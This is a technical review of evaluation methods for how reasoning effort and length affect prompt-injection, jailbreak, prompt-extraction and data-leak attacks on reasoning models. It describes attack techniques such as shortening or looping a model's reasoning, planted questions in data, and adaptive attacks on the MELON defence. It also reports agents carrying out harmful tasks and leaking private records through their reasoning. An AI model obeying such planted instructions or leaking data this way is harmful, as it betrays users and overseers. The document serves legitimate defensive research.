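OpenAI offers up to seven effort levels, from "none" to "max", and at each level its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance" that doesn't guarantee any number of tokens, and says that at low effort Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. The chosen level becomes part of the prompt, and other wording in the prompt can also lead Claude to reason more or less. An attack is text in the same prompt, so it may change the reasoning length even if the attacker wasn't trying to.

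Testing every model at its default level does not make the comparison equal, because the default is medium for GPT-5.5 but high for Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The setting can also affect more than the reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that effort controls how much work Claude puts into the whole response, so the final answer may be shorter at low effort. A judge might treat the answer differently for that reason alone.

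Comparing a model with and without reasoning is often impossible now, because Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not let customers turn reasoning off. Google's "minimal" level, available on some other models, usually means no reasoning but does not guarantee it. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text. In a prompt injection test, an unwanted tool call written this way would probably never run, so the attack would fail even though the model had followed the planted instruction.

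A hard limit usually covers the reasoning and the answer together. If an OpenAI model reaches it while still reasoning, the customer gets an incomplete response with no visible answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, far more than the 3,072 that He and colleagues allowed in their comparison of 11 jailbreaks. Evaluators should report incomplete attempts separately. Suppose that 20 of 100 high-effort attempts end without an answer and 4 of the other 80 succeed. The ASR is 4% of all attempts or 5% of completed ones. If a higher limit had let the other 20 finish, it could have been anywhere from 4% to 24%.

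Google's Gemini 2.5 models accept a token budget that applies only to reasoning, but they may go over it or stop well short of it.

### Budget forcing

Someone who runs an open-weight model can control its output token by token, and so can set the length of its reasoning much more precisely. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a simple way to do this called budget forcing. It relies on the special marker that a reasoning model writes when it has finished reasoning and is about to answer. The procedure is as follows:

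1. The evaluator sets a maximum number of reasoning tokens, a minimum, or both, and the model starts reasoning.
2. If the model reaches the maximum, the evaluator's software inserts the marker, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.
3. If the model tries to write the marker before reaching the minimum, the software blocks it and adds the word "Wait". The model carries on from there.
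4. The software repeats the third step until the reasoning is long enough, or until it has blocked the marker a set number of times.

In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the question and counted three.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried stating a token limit in the prompt. The model kept to the limit in only two of five runs, because it could not count tokens reliably. With budget forcing, it kept to the limit every time. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead of tokens, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total number of tokens hardly changed.

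Users of closed models generally cannot use budget forcing, because the provider controls how the model generates its reasoning. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests in which the user has written the beginning of the response.

Versions of the method differ in how strictly they enforce the budget. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, used budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens to test how well open models resist attacks. They cut the reasoning off at the budget and added "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish early. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a gentler version, which makes the end-of-reasoning marker more likely near 95% of the budget, forces it at the limit, and adds "wait" at most once. A model given 2,000 tokens has more chance to finish its reasoning under the gentler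 version, and is less likely to have to continue after it has finished.

A model that stops on its own after 500 tokens has usually reached a conclusion, often because the request was easy, but a model that software cuts off at that point may be in the middle of an argument. During an attack, it might have restated the request and listed what an answer would need, but not yet considered whether to give one. It could then comply with a request that it would have refused after another 200 tokens. A high attack success rate at a budget of 100 tokens may therefore come from interrupted reasoning, and is poor evidence about a model that reasons briefly without being cut off.

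Forced continuation can stop improving accuracy and may even reduce it. In Muennighoff's tests, it raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains levelled off after the software had blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. In one test on school mathematics in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. That test used a small model that was made to keep going after it had finished, so a model that writes 16,000 tokens because a problem needs them may do much better.

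### Requested effort and realised length

Because an effort level is only a request, an evaluator needs to record what the model did with it. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems write video games, reports both for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 47 tasks:

| Requested effort | Mean reasoning tokens | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 37,699 | 7 |
| High | 138,232 | 19 |
| Maximum | 189,210 | 18 |

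Reasoning was 3.7 times as long at high effort as at low effort, but only 37% longer at maximum effort than at high. If an attack succeeded equally often at high and maximum effort, the small increase in reasoning would be one possible explanation.

Tokens per success cannot substitute for realised length, because it adds up the tokens from all runs, including failures, and divides by the number of solved tasks. It can therefore be high at low effort simply because the agent solves fewer tasks. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro used almost the same number of tokens per solved task at every effort level. In the harder of two conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,274) than at high effort (11,652).

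### Why sorting attempts by length misleads

It might seem better to ignore the requested level and compare short reasoning with long reasoning directly. Suppose, however, that half of an evaluator's requests are clear and half are ambiguous. The model deals with the clear ones quickly and attacks on them rarely succeed. The ambiguous ones take longer and attacks on them succeed more often. Higher effort doubles the length of the reasoning and halves both success rates:

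| Requested effort | Type of request | Reasoning tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | 500 | 2% |
| Low | Ambiguous | 2,000 | 20% |
| High | Clear | 1,000 | 1% |
| High | Ambiguous | 4,000 | 10% |

Raising the effort from low to high halved the ASR on every type of request. With equal numbers of attempts in each row, the overall ASR fell from 11% to 5.5%. But grouping the same attempts by length makes longer reasoning appear to increase the ASR tenfold, from 1.5% for attempts with 1,000 tokens or fewer to 15% for those with 2,000 or more.

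Analysing clear and ambiguous requests separately could fix this example, but real requests differ in many ways that nobody has labelled. Comparing attempts at the same goal doesn't solve the problem either, because some attempts go better than others. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this when they sampled responses to each problem until one finished within a length limit. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit, whereas it had risen with budget forcing. On one problem they inspected, the short attempt took the right approach immediately, while the longer one kept backtracking. They suspect that the model usually writes less when it starts with a good approach, and more when it makes mistakes and has to correct them.

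A successful attack can also lengthen the reasoning, because a model that complies with a forbidden request may plan its answer there, which a refusal does not require.

Studies of ordinary tasks contain similar patterns. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models as agents operating a computer, and the models that used more reasoning tokens tended to pass fewer tests (correlation −0.70). But raising each model's effort from low to high improved the results of five, left four unchanged and worsened one. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), where a model translated a logic textbook into a form that a computer can check, failed attempts typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as successful ones. Hard items would produce this pattern even if extra reasoning helped on all of them, though the paper treats it as a sign that longer reasoning has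 little more to offer.

### Unusually long and unusually short reasoning in the o1 models

In January 2025 experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI has since replaced, Zaremba and colleagues compared attempts that had the same requested reasoning level but different actual reasoning lengths. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of attempts with the longest reasoning than on attempts of median length. The researchers attribute this to the model getting stuck in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping", and warn that attackers could cause this on purpose.

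Loops may well be part of the explanation, but as in the invented case, the longest reasoning might also come from the hardest or most ambiguous inputs. Attacks would then succeed more often there even without loops. An evaluator could test this by interrupting a random half of the attempts that pass a certain length and checking whether attacks succeed less often on those than on the rest, although the interruption could itself affect the answers.

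Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker can shorten the reasoning. They added material to a static attack to make the model reason less, and the attack became more successful. The addition shortened o1-mini's reasoning considerably more than o1-preview's, and the attack was also more effective on o1-mini. Most of their other attacks hardly changed the distribution of reasoning lengths, and a few shifted it towards longer reasoning, so shortened reasoning does not explain most of the successes in their study. Providers can monitor for unusually short reasoning, which makes this kind of attack easier to notice. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* found that attacks can also lengthen a model's reasoning.

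### Comparing by requested effort

Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking their pills. Those who stop may be sicker than those who continue, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the drug with the effect of being sicker. Trials therefore compare patients by the treatment researchers assigned them, whether or not they took it.

An evaluator should compare attempts by requested reasoning effort. The evaluator sets this level before the attempt begins, so neither the difficulty of the request nor the attack can influence it. A company can also control this level when it deploys a model. If an attack succeeds at high effort because it shortens the reasoning, it should count toward the high-effort success rate, since a company that chose high effort would have been exposed to it.

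Some of Zaremba's experiments group results by the computation requested, and others by the computation spent. In one, 40 human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five requested levels, in random order and without knowing which level they faced. But the charts for the automated adaptive attacker use the computation the model spent over a whole series of attempts, which ended at the first success or after 25 attempts. A series of 25 failures takes more computation than one that succeeds immediately, so low success would tend to go with high computation on these charts even if longer reasoning gave no protection.

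Comparing attack success rates (ASR) across requested effort levels measures the effect of the effort setting, which may differ from the effect of longer reasoning. An evaluator could divide the change in ASR by the change in average reasoning tokens, but this measures the effect of length only if the setting influences attack success solely through reasoning length. That assumption is doubtful for Claude because Anthropic's effort setting changes the whole response, not just the reasoning.

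Evaluators should publish the distribution of actual reasoning lengths at each reasoning level, for the same goals with and without the attack. An average can hide a small share of attempts that produces most of the successes. Suppose an attack makes the model skip its reasoning on one attempt in ten and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average length falls by only about 10%. If the attack succeeds on half of the attempts without reasoning and on 2% of the rest, the attack success rate is 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of the successes come from the attempts without reasoning.

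### Empty cells and hidden reasoning

Many of Zaremba's charts are grids, with the attacker's resources on one axis and the model's computation on the other. Grey cells mark combinations with too few samples, and their success rates may differ from those of neighbouring cells. The neighbouring cells may also contain few samples, so each one needs a sample count. If a cell has 20 attempts and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

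A comparison by reasoning length remains unfair even if evaluators run more attempts until they have enough responses at every length. Muennighoff and colleagues needed an average of 655 tries to get each response under 3,500 tokens, and these responses were unlikely to be typical of the model. When evaluators compare by requested effort instead, they can run more attempts at any level that has too few responses, unless the model does not support that level or too many of its responses come back incomplete. If an attack stops the model from reasoning at length at high effort, the evaluator should report that as a result and still give the ASR for that level.

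Evaluators can usually count a closed model's reasoning tokens but not read them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report the count. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or no reasoning text, and Google offers only summaries. The length of a summary doesn't indicate the length of the reasoning. Evaluators also can't tell from a count of 20,000 tokens whether the model was weighing the request carefully or repeating itself, so outsiders can't check the looping explanation on these models as they could on an open one.

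A single total is even less informative for agents, because many models reason between tool calls. In a prompt injection, the model may write thousands of tokens before it reads the planted text and very few between reading it and acting on it. The evaluator should record the token count for each step so readers can see how much the model reasoned after the attack arrived.

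## Whether longer reasoning lowers attack success

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini became harder to attack when they reasoned for longer. Developers usually defended models by training them on examples of attacks, but they cannot foresee every attack, and making models larger had helped little. The researchers did no such training for the tasks they studied and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect. On many tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell towards zero as the models used more computation. Later studies have found the same on some tasks, but no change or a rise in ASR on others.

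### OpenAI's experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini

In many of the experiments, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore everything inside a marked block that came before it. The attacker could write anything inside the block, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. The prompt included the rule to ignore the block, so there is no doubt about whether an attack succeeded.

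Zaremba and colleagues varied both the model's computation and the attacker's resources. They measured those resources by the length of the text for attacks that show the model many examples of the wrong behaviour, the number of tries for an attacking language model, and the number of planted instructions for a malicious web page. Attackers with more resources generally succeeded more often, but at any fixed level of resources, their success rate tended towards zero as the model's computation grew. The success rate of web page attacks fell to zero in most settings, including a harder version in which the model read a series of search results and only the last one contained the attack.

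In some of the mathematics tests, attack success rose and then fell as the model used more computation. When the attacker's goal was an answer seven times the correct one, the attack failed at the smallest amounts of computation. The researchers think the model could not yet follow the attacker's pattern, which required solving the problem and then multiplying the result. With a little more reasoning the model could follow the pattern, but with much more it stopped doing so.

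Longer reasoning also helped on nearly all tasks when the researchers used gradients to optimise the embeddings of the attacker's text. They optimised the embeddings on one set of problems and tested them on others. Without a limit on how large the embedding values could be, the attack soon succeeded almost every time. With a limit, more reasoning lowered the success rate, but an attacker who could optimise enough tokens still often succeeded at every level of computation tested. The models were most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

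The evidence from images is harder to interpret. More computation made a version of o1 better at classifying images altered to fool AI models, but it also improved accuracy on unaltered images, so some of the gain may be better image recognition. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) later found that, under strong image attacks, extra computation mainly helped models that training had already made robust.

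### Requests that may or may not break a rule

Longer reasoning did not clearly lower attack success when the attacker wanted help with misuse, such as phishing. The attack based on many examples succeeded less than 5% of the time on these requests, and up to 25% of the time when the requests were rephrased in the past tense. An attacking model that could revise its prompts succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute.

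Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring. The attacking model usually began by removing the harmful purpose from the request, leaving a request for general information that OpenAI's rules allow the model to provide. The judge still compared the answer with the original request and often counted it as a successful attack. There is no reason to expect more reasoning to reduce the number of these permitted answers.

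They compare a model to a judge. More time may help a judge apply the law more reliably, but not if the law is vague or the judge does not know it. They argue that a model can respond safely under attack only if it can tell the parts of its input apart, clear rules exist, it knows those rules, and it applies them correctly to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the last condition.

This explanation is plausible, but anyone could use it to dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the rule ambiguous afterwards. It is more convincing if the researchers pick out the clear cases before the attack. OpenAI did this with a set of unambiguous rules from its own guidelines, and longer reasoning did lower the success rate of the same kind of attacking model on this set. The two sets also differ in subject matter, so clarity may not be the only reason the results differ.

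A further test used 60 harmful requests that the researchers had checked against OpenAI's policies, each combined with 35 published jailbreaks. Its metric, goodness@0.1, measures how well the model does against the jailbreaks that work best:

1. For each request, a judge scores the model's responses to all 35 jailbreaks, with a higher score for a safer response.
2. The evaluator averages the worst 10% of those scores, which is three or four responses.
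3. The evaluator then averages the results over the 60 requests.

This metric represents an attacker who knows which jailbreaks suit a given request and picks one of them at random. If one jailbreak always worked and the other 34 never did, an ordinary average would look excellent, but this metric would show the weakness. The score rose almost steadily with computation. However, the metric is sensitive to false positives, because selecting the worst scores also selects responses that the judge wrongly marked as harmful. The jailbreaks were also static, so the test cannot show whether the clear requests or the weaker attacker made the difference.

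### The blind test with human attackers

Forty human red-teamers tried to get o1-preview to break its rules on erotic content, illegal behaviour, extremism and self-harm. At each of the five requested levels of reasoning, they continued until they had 20 different prompts that worked. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, which gave 80 prompts per level.

| Requested level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
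|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful prompt | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. This is stronger evidence than the automated tests on misuse, because people adapted their attacks without knowing which level they faced, and experts judged the results. But each average comes from only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the 95% interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest levels would run from about 1.1 to 3.7. The uncertainty is probably larger, because people learn as they make more attempts. The three middle levels show no trend.

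The transferred prompts succeeded about 29 times out of 80 at the lowest effort level and 15 times out of 80 at the highest. That difference of 17 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, treating the prompts as independent. It may exaggerate the effect of effort, because the lowest level was tested only with prompts that had worked at higher levels, and the highest only with prompts that had worked at lower ones. If it takes a stronger prompt to succeed at a higher level, the prompts used at the lowest level were stronger. This could widen the gap, but it could not create one if effort made no difference, because the prompts from all levels would then be equally strong.

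### Open models with a fixed token budget

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison in July 2025 on 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using budget forcing to set the reasoning at between 100 and 16,000 tokens. They ran three tests:

- **Prompt injection:** 500 tasks in which the material contained an unrelated question. In one, the model had to explain a law on company accounts, and the text about the law ended by asking what books are made of. Answering "paper" counted as a failure.
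- **Prompt extraction:** 570 attempts to make a model reveal a secret from its instructions.
- **Harmful requests:** 450 requests in 45 categories, with GPT-4o mini judging whether the model refused.

Robustness here is the share of attacks that fail, or one minus the ASR. Judged on final answers, QwQ-32B's robustness to prompt injection rose from about 35% with 100 tokens to about 75% with 16,000, and its robustness to extraction rose from about 60% to 80%. Most of the other models also improved on both tests. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

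In the first two tests, the prompt contained an explicit rule, such as one telling the model not to follow any instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning gave the models more chance to notice and apply this rule. The harmful requests came with no such rule, and the researchers suggest that ambiguity limited the benefit, as in OpenAI's experiments. The attacks were the same at every budget, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to longer reasoning. Cutting off the reasoning at 100 tokens may also account for some of the improvement.

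The result on harmful requests may also be flat because models decide early whether to comply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested this on four open reasoning models. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. When a model wrote several new endings from the first fifth of a chain of thought, the final decision was nearly always the same. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point did not change this.

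The response to an obviously harmful request is easy to predict, so an early signal does not prove that the reasoning is useless. But the same study compared the models with and without reasoning, and the decision was the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where reasoning did change the decision, it mostly shifted each model toward either complying or refusing. Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and Phi-4-reasoning complied with more requests, both harmful and harmless, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Reasoning did not make any of the four better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

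*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also found more compliance with reasoning switched on. On about 2,000 harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for Qwen3-32B. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that jailbreaks almost always worked better with reasoning on. These results don't contradict the flat curves from Wu and colleagues, who varied the length of reasoning but never switched it off. Switching reasoning on can change more than its length, because a developer may have trained the model to behave differently in the two modes.

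### Why the reasoning text looks less safe as it grows

Wu and colleagues then judged the same kinds of test on the reasoning text instead of the final answer, and most of the results reversed. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its robustness to extraction fell by roughly 60 points, and on harmful requests the models typically lost 20 to 40 points. They call this an "inverse scaling law" and support it with a mathematical argument.

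Let F(L) be the event that a forbidden string, such as a secret password, has appeared somewhere in the first L tokens. Any chain of thought that contains the string in its first 100 tokens also contains it in its first 16,000, so

P[F(100)] ≤ P[F(16,000)]

This is correct, but it is true of any string in any text. The chance that the word "paper" has appeared, for example, also cannot fall as a text gets longer. Budget forcing makes the argument apply exactly, because the software treats the first 100 tokens the same way whether the budget is 100 or 16,000. For tests that search for a fixed string, measured robustness would therefore start at 100% with a budget of zero and, apart from chance, could only fall or stay level as the budget grew.

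The direction of the trend therefore follows from the definition, and only its size is a finding about the models. Harmful requests are a partial exception, because a language model judges the whole text and might judge it less harshly if a refusal appears later. The argument would not apply in the same way to effort levels, since a model at high effort may write different text from the first token.

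The second step of the argument concerns the size. If every token has at least a probability p of being forbidden, whatever came before it, then

P[F(L)] ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.01%, this gives 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. The formula is valid, but its assumption that p stays constant is doubtful. A model that has noticed a planted question and dismissed it may have almost no reason to answer it later, so p could be practically zero from then on. The results for R1-Qwen-14B provide a rough check. If 10% of the chains contain the forbidden string after 100 tokens and the risk per token stayed constant, only about 0.5% would still be free of it after 5,000 tokens. If the true figure at 16,000 was near 20%, the average risk must have dropped sharply. Some prompts may also carry far less risk than others.

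A forbidden string in the reasoning can even be a sign that the defence is working. To reject the question about books, a model might write in its reasoning that the data contains a question about what books are made of, that the answer is paper, and that it should ignore the question. A search for "paper" counts this as a failure, even though the user receives what they asked for.

### When visible reasoning does harm

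Wu and colleagues themselves say that lower robustness in the reasoning is not always a practical danger. In most prompt injections, the attacker wants to change the final output or make the agent do something, so an answer that appears only in the chain of thought achieves nothing. With harmful requests, the danger depends on what the reasoning contains. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous wherever the user can read them, unlike a sentence that names the weapon and declines to help.

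In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), switching reasoning on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that revealed protected records from 55% to 42%. But with reasoning on, 65% of its responses revealed them in the answer or the reasoning. Reasoning therefore made the model safer if an attacker could see only the answer, but less safe if the attacker could also see the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce the leaks that appeared only there.

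*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found the same split when agents combined information from several tools. Sensitive conclusions appeared in 89.4% of final answers without reasoning and 81.4% with it. With reasoning, another 11.0% of cases leaked only in the reasoning itself, for a total of 92.4%.

Some risk remains even when providers hide the chain of thought. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed passwords in its answers but often did so in the reasoning summaries that Google's interface returns. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that models sometimes fail to separate their reasoning from their answer and copy private data from the reasoning into the answer, and that a prompt injection can cause this. Wu and colleagues also cite a public competition to extract the hidden reasoning of o1-preview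 and o1-mini, in which attackers succeeded at least ten times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Tool calls are different because they can do damage even if nobody reads the reasoning. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call tools in the middle of their reasoning, then planted instructions to make an unwanted call. The robustness of Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% with 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000. The chance of at least one bad call can only rise with length, just like the chance of a forbidden string. But counting any bad call as a successful attack is appropriate here, because a model that sends an email halfway through its reasoning cannot take it back by reaching the right conclusion later. The experiment only simulated tool calls, since these models had no built-in ability to make them while reasoning.

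### Comparisons at different effort levels in 2026

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the broadest comparison of prompt injection across effort levels. They planted questions in material that a model had to translate, edit or search for information, and used the same 1,168 examples at every level. The table shows how often each model answered the planted question.

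| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0% | 15.0% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 38.4% | 29.2% | 26.5% | 24.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45.5% | 46.6% | 45.2% | 32.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 20.7% | 17.6% | 14.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 12.2% | – |

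Every model had a lower attack success rate at high effort than with no or minimal reasoning. The rate fell with each increase in effort for GPT-5.4, but for both Claude models it rose slightly at low effort before falling. The rise for Claude Opus 4.6 is less than twice its standard error if the two runs are treated as separate samples, so it could be due to chance, although the similar rise for Sonnet makes that less likely.

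A model can also avoid answering a planted question by dropping the suspicious text, which is a mistake if the user asked for a full translation. Hermon and colleagues designed their examples to detect this. For example, the task might be to list the universities in a document that contains a planted question asking which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" obeyed the question, one that includes Stanford in its list treated the question as data, and one that leaves Stanford out ignored it. On average, high effort reduced obedience by 12.6 points and increased ignoring by only 0.9 points, so the models did not become more secure just by discarding text.

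However, the average combines tasks with different results. When GPT-5.4 edited documents, high effort cut the rate at which it obeyed planted questions from 46.2% to 17.2%, but doubled the rate at which it ignored them from 23.1% to 46.2%. In translation, both rates fell. The improvement for GPT-5.4 Mini at extra-high effort may be partly due to failed translations. At least 73% of its translations fitted none of the three categories because they were refusals, off topic or incoherent, and such outputs are unlikely to contain the attacker's answer.

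Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Climbing the Hill*, using an attacking model that they had trained against GPT-5.6 Terra. With one attempt, the ASR was 19.4% at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, it was 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The ten-attempt difference between low and high is about 1.6 standard errors if the 560 test cases at each level are treated as separate samples, so it may be due to chance. The target and the tasks also differ from those of Hermon and colleagues, so the trained attacker may not be the only reason for the smaller effect.

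Longer reasoning can make a model much less likely to comply fully with harmful requests when the harm is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful requests, spreading the parts of each one through a long document so that the model had to put them together to see what it was helping with. In documents of 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b avoided fully complying in 12% of cases at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no surrounding document, the rates were 72%, 91% and 92%.

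This may be because models recognise harm more often at higher effort. In an analysis of the smaller gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on documents of 16,000 tokens, the model put the pieces together but failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. Fu and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and that better recognition may not be the only cause. They also counted a response as unsafe only if it received the judge's maximum score, so some "safe" responses may have partly helped an attacker.

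In other results, attacks succeeded more often with more reasoning. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, found that switching reasoning on raised the success of prompt injections against Qwen-Flash in nearly all settings. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, the ASR for GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% at low effort to 94% at high effort, and the rise came entirely from tasks the user requested. When the user was malicious, the agent did the harmful task in 4 of 8 cases at low effort and in all 7 recorded cases at high effort. When a well-meaning user had overlooked a danger, such as a damp cloth near a power strip, the agent did the task in 12 of 17 cases at low effort and 16 of 17 at high effort. These cases count towards the ASR even though nobody is attacking. Prompt injections succeeded in 10 of 11 cases at both levels.

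Small tests can also show an effect in either direction by chance. In the pilot for *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), 5 of 12 injections succeeded without reasoning and 1 of 11 with it. In the follow-up, 2 of 12 succeeded without reasoning and 3 of 12 with it. Someone who saw only the pilot might have concluded that reasoning was a strong defence.

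### Recognising the attack and carrying it out

An attack succeeds only if the model goes along with it and then manages to do what the attacker wants. If R is the probability that the model rejects the attack, and A is the probability that it completes the attacker's task when it does not reject it, then

ASR = (1 − R) × A

Longer reasoning can raise both R and A, which push the ASR in opposite directions. This invented example shows how the rate can rise and then fall:

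| Effort | R (rejects the attack) | A (can complete the task) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Medium | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| High | 95% | 100% | 5% |

In OpenAI's test where the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, more reasoning at first made the attack possible, because at very low compute the model could not do the arithmetic the attack required.

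In the robot-arm study, no model refused anything at any effort level, so R was zero and the ASR measured only A. In the ten failures at low effort, the agent tried to do the task and could not. High effort made the agent more competent but had no resistance to strengthen. This result shows that longer reasoning does not create caution in a model that has none in that setting, but it provides little evidence about a model that sometimes refuses.

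Where the attacker's task is easy, A is close to 100% from the start and only R can change. Any of the models could say what books are made of or which state Stanford is in, and in these tests longer reasoning usually lowered the ASR. The same applies to the harmful requests spread through long documents. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b complied fully in 88% of cases at low effort, so it already had the ability. As a control, Fu and colleagues built harmless tasks in the same way, and gpt-oss-20b pieced together at least 95% of them at every document length. An evaluator can estimate A separately by giving the model a permitted task of the same difficulty at each effort level.

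Longer reasoning seems to raise R more when the model has something to work out. In the mathematics tests and those of Wu and colleagues, the prompt contained a rule that the model had to follow despite distracting text. In the long documents, the model had to discover that the request was harmful. Extra reasoning can help with either task. If a request is openly harmful, the model may decide almost immediately, so further reasoning adds little. If the rule is unclear, longer reasoning may lead the model to conclude that it is allowed to answer, and the judge may disagree.

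Some results do not fit this account. The planted questions were equally easy at every effort level, so ability cannot explain why the Claude models did slightly worse at low effort than with no reasoning. Ability also does not obviously explain why Qwen3 models were more likely to answer harmful requests with reasoning on, unless they had been failing to produce usable answers without it. These results could come from how the developer trained each mode, but these comparisons cannot test that. A better experiment would use one model at several effort levels and independently vary the clarity of the rule and the difficulty of the attacker's task, with enough goals in each combination to measure refusals and failed attempts separately.

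## Attackers who know the defence

Most of the evidence that longer reasoning helps models resist attacks comes from static attacks, which are not tailored to the defence. Wu and colleagues ran the same attacks at every token budget, and Hermon and colleagues planted the same questions at every effort level. A determined attacker would find out how the model defends itself and adapt the attack. A defence that stops nearly every static attack may stop very few adaptive ones.

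### What makes an attack adaptive

Researchers use the word "adaptive" for quite different attacks. Three questions separate them:

- What does the attacker know about the defence?
- What feedback does the attacker get from earlier attempts?
- Did the attacker change the method to fit this defence?

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets a strict standard for testing defences. The developer fully specifies the defence, and the attacker then uses knowledge of it to build an attack limited only by the threat model. If the developer later changes the defence, the attacker may study the new version too.

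Running a standard optimiser against a model does not test its defence against an attacker who knows how that defence works, even though the optimiser learns from the model's responses. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a defence that draws several responses from a model and selects one. Its test of "adaptive attacks" uses PAIR, a method in which a language model rewrites a request after each refusal. PAIR succeeded on 18% of requests against one model, with or without the selection step. But the test used PAIR in its usual form, which does not exploit the way the defence selects a response, so an attacker who knew how the selection worked might have done better.

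People rarely design attacks by hand against a particular language model defence, according to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026). Gradients are less useful for changing words than for changing image pixels, and modern systems often combine several defences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of feedback from the effect of knowing the defence. It tests MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs an agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from planted text, and MELON raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, a static attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. An automated search that used feedback but no information about MELON succeeded in 76%, and adding information about how MELON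 works raised this to 95%. Feedback accounted for most of the increase, but knowing the defence still cut the share of scenarios in which the attack failed from 24% to 5%.

### From ciphers to image classifiers

The idea that a defence should withstand people who understand it is much older than AI. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, as long as the key stayed secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". For a reasoning model, this principle means assuming attackers know that the model reasons before answering and at what effort level.

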